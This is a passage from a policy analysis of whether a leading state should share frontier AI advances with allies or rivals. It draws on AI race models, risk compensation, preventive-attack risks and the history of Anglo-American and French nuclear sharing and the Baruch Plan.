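The American government may lack the legal authority to give such an order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it make companies fill government orders first when national defence requires it, and demand information from them. Joe Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order that made developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Forcing a company to give its weights to a foreign government would go much further. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. In 1984 it held that the constitution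 can require the government to pay for trade secrets it takes, as it must for other property. Companies mostly protect weights and training methods as trade secrets.

The government has clearer power to forbid sharing. It can require a licence before a company exports a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A pact would need this power too, because a company that published its model's weights would give outsiders what members had to make promises to get.

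Access is the simplest thing to buy, since companies already sell it. Weights would cost more, and training methods would probably cost the most, since the recipients could become the seller's competitors. The seller could also lose legal protection for a trade secret if the recipients leaked it.

Persuasion might work best for safety methods and incident reports, because a company gives up little by sharing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profit instead. Even a willing government would need the cooperation of many firms to keep its promises. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would do much of the checking under an agreement, and that each has its own secrets and incentives.

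### When the other side gains more

Two states may turn down a pact that benefits both of them, even if neither would cheat and both can afford it. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states worry about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with others, because a partner may later become an enemy. In his formula, a state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which the other side gains more, where *k* measures how much the state minds that gap.

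Say a pact brings the leader 3 and the follower 6, and the leader values it at its own gain minus *k* times the gap between the two gains. If *k* is 0.5, the leader values the pact at 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and accepts. If *k* is 2, the value is 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, so the leader refuses. The follower could change this by giving the leader 1 of its 6. The gains would then be 4 and 5, and the leader would value the pact at 4 − 2 × 1 = 2.

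Bargaining over such payments can prevent a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Thomas Schelling with seeing that states' shared interest in cooperating competes with each side's wish for the best terms. Unequal prospects can also weaken a pact between states that care only about their own gains. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries that would each have half the control over AI in an open race, and whose agreement could last 18.9 months. If the leader instead expected 60% of the control, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement could last only 2.9 months.

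Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states mind a rival's larger gain only when the rival could use it against them. If war would do each side more harm than good, a gap in wealth is harmless and the two can cooperate. By this reasoning, the United States and China could share medical discoveries fairly easily but would struggle to share transformative AI, because it might make an attack worthwhile.

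Worries about which state gains more are worst when only two states take part. Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter less as more states join, because a state that falls behind one partner can gain on others. That favours pacts among many allies over an exchange between the United States and China. Bringing other countries into that exchange might calm both governments' worries, but secrets could also leak from each new member.

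## Could sharing make the race more dangerous?

A pact can do harm even if every member keeps its promises. Sharing might produce a closer and more reckless race, encourage states to take more risk, frighten a rival outside the alliance, or put dangerous AI in more hands. How serious each danger is depends on what the leader shares and with whom.

### Why a close race can be reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

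A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If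 sharing halved the lead, the risk would rise to 60%.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know less. The table applies them to a race in which *µ* is 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

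In the first row, two ignorant teams both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a one-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When everyone's capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity and *µ* are both low.

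Extra teams usually add to the danger because they make a close contest more likely. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* about companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of disaster, while merging companies can reduce that risk. A leader that gives training methods to an ally with no frontier programme may therefore add a competitor to the race, while a joint laboratory could reduce the number of competitors.

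*Racing to the Precipice* also gives a reason to share. Armstrong and colleagues list shared technologies, shared discoveries and joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. In their formula, giving away half the lead does no harm if it also halves the enmity. The paper does not estimate how much sharing an AI advance would reduce a rival's enmity, and a government could not easily measure this beforehand.

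### When a small lead matters less

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, two states each give up some performance for safety, as in the earlier paper. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

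States generally take more risks when a small lead decides the race. If the outcome depends heavily on luck, cutting back on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so neither state cuts back much.

Public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut back on safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When states don't know even their own capability, the race is never more dangerous than under private information, but a government can hardly choose not to know its own capability.

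Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of a close, public race. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 revealed how far the Soviets had come. A hurried American test failed in December, and a launch succeeded in January. The missile gap illustrates the opposite danger, in which a state hurries because it wrongly believes it is behind. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

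According to the paper, a lead is likely to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is fast and predictable. Frontier AI has moved in that direction since 2023, when the paper cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. The paper's case for openness early in a technology's development is therefore weaker for AI now.

Both models leave out agreements. Each state chooses its safety level once, so it cannot reward or punish the other later. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when each state can make its conduct depend on the other's. In the continuing race that Fudenberg and Koh model, for example, a company can punish its rival for speeding up only once it sees what the rival has done. The same information that makes a single contest more reckless can therefore hold a pact together, but rivals that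 share details of their progress without promising restraint only make the race more dangerous.

### A desperate follower

A wide gap between the leader and a follower has dangers too. Stafford and colleagues model states that choose when to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. A state with more knowledge can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. In one of their examples, a follower that deploys the best version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk.

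Helping a hostile and capable follower catch up makes it more careful, because it would otherwise gamble on its inferior AI. If the follower is not very hostile, or is too weak to win, helping it adds to the risk, because it would otherwise wait. China is a capable follower and the rivalry is intense, so sharing with it could reduce the risk in this model, though *Racing to the Precipice* implies the opposite.

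The models disagree because they assume knowledge has different effects. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability only helps a team win, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues it also helps a state avoid accidents. An AI advance that makes a system more powerful without making it easier to control fits the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* better.

An experiment with people gives some support to the worry about desperate followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

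Players chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players took more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Players were also much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had done so on the previous move. In this game the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a disaster would hurt both sides.

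### When safer technology leads to more risk

Even sharing safety methods, which seems the least controversial form of sharing, could make the race more dangerous, because people often respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites racing drivers as a case with especially strong evidence of a large effect. In AI, a method that makes models more reliable may lead a company to release a more capable model than it would otherwise have dared to.

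The essay explains the effect with a model in which a single developer chooses how much capability, *C*, to build, and others do an amount of safety work, *S*. In a simple version, everyone survives with probability exp(−*C*/*S*), and the developer then gets *C* + 1, where the 1 is the value of life without AI. A catastrophe is worth 0. Adding capability raises the developer's payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + 1) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer stops where these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − 1.

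| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen without a limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen with a limit of 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 1 | 88% |

Without a limit, each doubling of safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer still considers itself better off, because it values the extra capability more than it minds the extra risk. But people who share the risk without sharing the gains are worse off. With a limit, more safety work at first makes the developer more willing to build something dangerous, then reduces the risk. Aviation followed a similar path. Early aircraft were so dangerous that few people flew, which kept the number of crashes low. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

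Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in a race. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states can hold off deploying while one is ahead if a state's most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster per deployment. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower still waits but the leader deploys a weaker version. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version. A safety method that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, while one that cut it almost to nothing would lower it. At higher enmity, states are already willing to deploy dangerous systems, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially.

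Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model, predicts that risk compensation will usually cancel part of a safety gain in AI, as it does with seat belts, although competition can cancel all of it. According to the essay, a net increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice because it would require both a method that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Safety methods help most when developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, because those developers have no room to respond by taking more risk.

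Faster safety progress can also make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets companies that hold back advance more quickly, so they give up less by not racing. Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant 0.4 per unit of time whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and profits match those in one of the paper's examples. If safety advances at 50% of the top speed of capabilities, lasting restraint is impossible. At 75%, both racing and restraint can last. At 85%, the companies have no reason to race, whatever happens.

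Safety methods are therefore most likely to backfire when fear of an accident is the main thing holding a state back, the state would still gain a lot from more capability, and the method removes only a modest part of the danger. A sharing pact can guard against this by pairing the methods with a capability limit like the one in the table. Allies and rivals could both use such a limit, though rivals would need stronger checks to trust it.

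### The rival outside the alliance

When allies pool their AI advances, the state they leave out may fear a decisive defeat. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that a rival would therefore have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The rival might limit itself to cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the victim would not risk nuclear war in response.

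They see only three ways for a state to pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence could do, the state might keep its project secret, or its adversaries might believe they could still win. A successful alliance would struggle to meet any of these conditions. A large group of governments could not easily hide a joint project, outsiders would realize from its existence how much was at stake, and a commanding lead would end the rival's hope of winning.

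The argument depends on AI being able to defeat a nuclear power, which the political scientist James Fearon doubts. In the collection that Perry World House published with RAND, an American research organisation, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep vital systems off computer networks. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A rival may therefore attack to prevent a breakthrough that would never have worked. Secret sabotage may also be hard to trace, and so hard to deter.

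Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. Agreements to share technology are an example of the third. An alliance could therefore calm an outsider by offering it some benefits, but not if the allies use the same technology to make themselves invulnerable.

The opposing case is that a secure lead gives the alliance time to be careful. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this. Suppose pooling raises the alliance's lead over its rival from 0.3 to 0.6. If enmity stays at 0.5, the safety level the alliance can maintain rises from 0.6 to the maximum of 1. If pooling also frightens the rival and raises enmity to 0.8, the safety level is 0.75, still above the original 0.6. By this reasoning, an alliance helps as long as its lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

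But the formula leaves out war and sabotage, and it assumes that the alliance will use its lead to work on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a drawback of building the lead. Researchers use AI systems to study how to make AI safe. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of systems is available for that work for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Pooling existing advances need not speed up development, but an alliance that pools them in order to win the race will probably speed it up.

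The risk of a preventive attack gives an alliance reason to show its rival that it is holding back. If the alliance promises to stop at a certain level of capability and lets outsiders check, the rival has less reason to attack than if it sees only a growing lead. Chinese officials already complain about exclusive American partnerships on AI, but these complaints don't show that China would attack over them.

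### More people who could cause harm

AI can make dangerous knowledge easy to produce. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* by Emery‑Xu and colleagues describes how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates in a few hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. Finding a molecule is much easier than making and using it, but wider access to such tools removes one obstacle.

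Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study what could happen if smaller states and armed groups obtained highly capable AI. They treat expected harm from terrorism as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of each attack. If wider access doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, expected harm would quadruple even if attacks became no more severe. Kempkey and colleagues think AI that helps plan attacks is likely to raise both, but they don't estimate by how much.

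The researchers also describe how military skills spread between conflicts. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. This is only an analogy for AI, because the spread so far has been of human skill in using drones. A government or armed group fighting for survival may also deploy a system it cannot reliably control, though the researchers consider this more speculative.

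Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, examined openness, the most extreme form of sharing, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because their effects differ. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the long term, openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives, so a developer that slowed down to use a safety method might lose. Openness about safety techniques and goals looks beneficial in both the short and long term.

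Bostrom wrote about openness to everyone, but a pact shares only with chosen members, so it may add few new actors. In this respect, sharing among allies can be more dangerous than sharing between rivals. China can already build powerful models, so giving it another would add to its capabilities without creating a new developer. But sharing weights with ten allies that have no frontier models could create ten new holders, each with its own officials, contractors and security failures.

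Open models also reduce how much danger a pact can add. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so giving an ally a weaker model adds little danger. Sharing a model well beyond the best open one adds much more. Giving allies access to such a model is safer than giving them its weights, because the owner can withdraw access later.

### Which kinds of sharing are affected

The table applies the four arguments to the main things a leader could share. It shows only the direction of the effects, because nobody has measured their size.

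| What the leader shares | A closer race | More risk-taking | A frightened outsider | More people who could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about its progress | Leaves the gap alone, but may make a close race more reckless | Little effect | Worse if they reveal a commanding lead | Little effect |
| Safety methods | Little effect, unless they also improve capability | The main danger | Little effect | Little effect |
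| Access to a model | Some effect, mainly through distillation | Little effect | Worse if it speeds up the allies' military or AI research | Some effect, which the owner can limit |
| Weights | Large effect if a rival receives them | Little effect | Worse if only allies receive them | Large effect |
| Training methods | The largest effect if a rival receives them | Little effect, unless they make powerful models seem safer | Worse if only allies receive them | Large effect if the recipient has chips |
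| Work in a joint laboratory | Removes a race if members close their own programmes | Depends on the laboratory's rules | Worse if it excludes a major rival | Small effect if the weights stay in the laboratory |

A closer race between rivals is most worrying when they share weights and training methods but both remain free to race. It is much less of a concern when a joint laboratory replaces their separate programmes. A closer race among allies matters less because they have less reason to fear one another's success. For them, the larger concern is how a state outside the alliance reacts, which depends on what the allies build together and how much of it that state can see.

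Sharing safety methods almost entirely avoids three of the four dangers, whether the recipient is an ally or a rival. The remaining danger is that the recipient may use the methods to justify deploying a more powerful system. A leader therefore has good reason to ask the recipient to limit its AI capabilities in return, especially when the method makes a dangerous system only somewhat safer.

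## What happened when nuclear allies shared secrets?

A leading country that asks allies to limit their own work must convince them that it will keep sharing. The best-documented test of such a promise is the exchange of atomic secrets between the United States and Britain, which began during the Second World War, broke down in 1946 and resumed in 1958. The United States refused for years to help France, then helped it in secret.

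The British and French cases both involved sharing among allies. Each country built its own bomb, so these cases are better evidence of when a leader shares than of whether sharing persuades a follower to hold back.

### The wartime bargain

Britain was ahead at first. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, before the United States had committed to building one. Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, and the British responded coolly. Within about a year the American project had overtaken Britain's, and in December 1942 Roosevelt cut the flow of information to Britain. Britain had good scientists but could not spare the money, labour and safe sites for the huge plants that a bomb required.

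Winston Churchill pressed Roosevelt to resume the exchange, and the two signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), justifies the deal by the speed to be gained from pooling British and American brains and resources. It has four main terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
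- Neither would pass information to third parties without the other's consent.
- Scientists working on the same part of the project in the two countries would exchange information fully, but the two sides would settle case by case what to share about building and running large plants.
- The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

Roosevelt's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought Britain could contribute little. Roosevelt overruled them, so loyalty to a wartime ally probably mattered as much as American need.

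In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Their *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944), reproduced by the Office of the Historian, said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. But hardly any American officials knew of this promise. Roosevelt died the following April, and his staff had filed the American copy among papers about the navy.

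### The United States stops sharing

Once the bomb worked, the United States no longer needed British scientists, but Britain still needed American help because it planned to build reactors to make plutonium and had no experience running large ones.

In November 1945 Harry Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant, as the State Department official Arneson recounted in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee argued that Britain had given up atomic work at home for the joint project and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might include designs for a plutonium plant. American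 officials also worried about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and about upsetting United Nations negotiations on international control.

Congress then made most sharing illegal, with no exemption for Britain. The McMahon Act of August 1946 barred exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Under the act (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946), anyone who passed on restricted data to give a foreign country an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison, and the penalty could be death if the aim was to injure the United States.

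The Act has other explanations besides American self-sufficiency. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if it had. The exposure in early 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included the British physicist Alan Nunn May, also helped supporters of secrecy. But Truman already knew about the wartime agreements when he refused Attlee's request, months before the Act passed. The Act therefore hardened an existing policy. This history supports the view that a leading country may stop sharing once it can manage alone, whatever an earlier leader promised.

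The United States still needed uranium. Under a deal of July 1946, it split new ore equally with Britain. Britain had more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. The Americans reopened negotiations in late 1947 to get the British stockpile and a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo, and they succeeded. The agreement of January 1948, known as the *modus vivendi*, also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its formal veto over American use of the bomb.

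In return, the United States agreed to exchange information in nine areas, such as health and safety, isotopes and low-power reactors. *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries* (Lay, 1953), a report to the National Security Council, shows that nearly six years later only six of the areas were active and nobody had added a new one. The rules excluded anything directly and mainly about weapons or the plants that made material for them. Britain had given up its strongest leverage and received almost nothing that would help it build a bomb.

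### The leak through Klaus Fuchs

The exchange also gave a Soviet spy access to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had worked on Britain's atomic project since 1941 and was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he went to the United States with a team of British scientists in 1943. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944, and would probably never have worked there without the Quebec Agreement.

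Fuchs was also a valuable colleague. *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, credits him with developing many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first bombs. The Americans had to expose their work to him to get his contribution.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Most estimates of how much time Fuchs saved it are about one or two years. The Nuclear Museum attributes that range to some experts, while History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway, in a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), estimates that all the stolen secrets together saved months or even years. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote at the time that espionage had let his scientists bypass many laborious stages.

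Another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, later said that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Soviet scientists had reason to play down the spies' help, and former intelligence officers had reason to exaggerate it. Flerov's estimate is still persuasive, because a stolen design did not supply the reactors, plutonium and conventional explosives, which the Soviet Union had to make for itself.

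Nobody exposed Fuchs as a spy until 1950, so his case cannot explain why sharing stopped in 1946. But his arrest that February did damage an attempt to restart it. The United States, Britain and Canada were discussing a bargain that resembled a sharing pact, in which Britain would leave most bomb production to North America and receive some American-made bombs. They suspended the talks on his arrest. Although the talks never produced the bargain, British government historians argue in the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, partly because the Americans had spies of their own.

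American officials still feared leaks. Lay's report told them to assume that the Soviet Union would learn a very high proportion of whatever they disclosed to allies. But they had decided that some information was worth sharing even if it leaked, so the new policy favoured telling allies more, especially about the effects of atomic weapons and about Soviet forces, while withholding weapon designs.

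### Britain's bomb and the 1958 agreement

The loss of American help did not stop Britain from building nuclear weapons. It had announced its plutonium reactors before the McMahon Act passed, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos already understood the American design well. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, and carried out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test in November 1957.

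The following summer, Congress changed the law. The amendment of 2 July 1958, now part of the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, let the president share weapon design information with an ally only if that ally had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Its opening states that both countries have made such progress.

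The *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (UK Government, 1958) let the United States and Britain give each other information to improve their nuclear weapons. The United States also agreed to sell Britain a complete nuclear engine for a submarine and enough enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. Neither country could transfer finished weapons, and each needed the other's permission to pass on what it received.

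The 1958 agreement gave Britain a firmer promise than the Hyde Park memorandum had. Congress had authorised it, and neither country could unilaterally end the information exchange during the first ten years. After that, either could leave at the end of each five-year term with a year's notice. But even while the agreement was in force, either government could refuse to share a particular item if it judged the risk unreasonable.

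By 1958 Britain had more to offer the United States than it had in 1946. Its scientists had their own designs to compare with American ones, and in February 1958 it agreed to host American missiles that could not reach Moscow from the United States. Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* (1959) records a May 1959 amendment to the two countries' atomic energy agreement. The amendment allowed Britain to buy non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons and to trade plutonium for American enriched uranium.

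The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a rival explanation, because it alarmed Americans about Soviet science and missiles. About three weeks later, Dwight Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came two weeks after that, so it cannot have prompted the promise. Both leaders also wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when Eisenhower had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

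These explanations are compatible. Sputnik and Suez help explain why the United States acted in 1957 and 1958, and Britain's bomb explains why Britain was the ally that qualified. France had not yet tested a weapon, so it did not meet the condition of substantial progress.

### Secret help for France

France tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States still would not help its nuclear programme. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents introduced by the historian William Burr, attributes this to American fears that a French force could start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war. It also cites a dispute with Charles de Gaulle, the French president, over how to organise the Western alliance. Bundy (1964), in *US Nuclear and Strategic Delivery System Assistance to France*,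 passed on an order not to aid the French programme, but France continued it without American help.

De Gaulle left office in 1969. That December the French asked for American help with their missiles. Richard Nixon decided to help after meeting the new French president, Georges Pompidou, in February 1970. At first he approved only "minimal aid" to make existing missiles more reliable, along with talks on nuclear safety. American officials could explain the principles of coded locks for nuclear weapons, but not the details. The French said the missile advice saved them time and money.

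In *WMD Junction's US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais writes that the United States changed its policy because it recognised that it could not stop the French programme and might as well take a stake in it. Helping France would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union and reveal more about French forces. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the United States really wanted "the basic orientation of French policy" in return.

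Kissinger also used the help to gain influence. He planned to release information slowly to keep the French wanting more, and to play France off against Britain so that Europe would not unite against the United States. When the United States and France fell out over the October 1973 Middle East war, work on the most sensitive French requests stalled, although some of the earlier missile help continued. The United States also told the British about the safety talks, despite agreeing with France to tell no third parties.

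The most sensitive request was for "negative guidance". French scientists would describe what they were doing or planning, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track, without handing over a design. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* compares this to 20 questions. Such answers can reveal a lot, since three are enough to pick the best of eight designs if each answer rules out half the remaining options.

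In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked the United States for guidance on a warhead trigger. Kissinger thought this would not need Congress's consent, because the Americans would only be criticising French ideas. But in October 1975 the White House had still not approved the request, for fear of breaking the law. The claim that France did receive the guidance rests mainly on the political scientist Richard Ullman, who interviewed more than 100 former officials for a 1989 article. Tertrais treats the documents as confirmation, while Burr finds they confirm the claim only in part and leave the date unknown. In 1985 the two governments signed an agreement that gave their cooperation a firmer legal basis.

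### Should an ally build its own first?

In both cases the United States shared bomb secrets more readily with an ally that could already build a bomb. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares with a close follower because it fears losing the race, but American officials had little fear of losing one to Britain or France. They were more willing to share once an ally had the bomb because doing so would no longer create a new nuclear power, and the ally had more to give in return.

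The French case also shows that nuclear capability does not guarantee help. France waited ten years after its first test for American help, which came only after relations with Washington had improved. Britain had waited less than six years. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of capability, friendship and fear of the Soviet Union, especially since both involve the same technology and the United States as the leading power.

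The 1958 condition would be a poor model for a pact meant to slow an AI race. It rewarded Britain for building the weapon, and an ally that had held back would have received no design information. A leader that wants its allies to stay out of dangerous AI work would have to give its most reliable promises to those that have not built a frontier model.

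## Has sharing technology bought restraint or safety from others?

The American law of 1958 rewarded Britain for building a bomb. Ten years later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build one. The treaty is the best evidence that sharing can lead to restraint, although scholars disagree about how much of the restraint came from the technology. Sharing between rivals has a poorer record. The Soviet Union turned down American offers to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 and to share missile defences in the 1980s. In the 1960s, American officials did explain to the Soviets how to put locks on nuclear weapons, which was easier because they asked for nothing in return.

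### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. After meeting Roosevelt, Bohr believed he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly suspected that he might be a security risk. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace how similar ideas became official American policy within two years and look for lessons for AI.

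Consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed plan in March 1946. They doubted that inspections alone could stop a country from diverting uranium to weapons, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the material a bomb could use and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the agency had "denatured", or made useless for bombs. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages.

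The consultants also planned for the agency's collapse. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if each seized the plants on its own territory. But their plan relied partly on a way of denaturing nuclear fuel that doesn't work.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a harsher version of the plan on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

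Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

The two plans put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn how much uranium the Soviet Union had and then leave the agreement with its bombs intact. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secret resources and its secret scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the agreement. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building any.

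Better timing would probably not have saved the negotiations. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Soviet officials feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers. They also expected that the United States would in practice control any United Nations agency. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention ended the plan's chances, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

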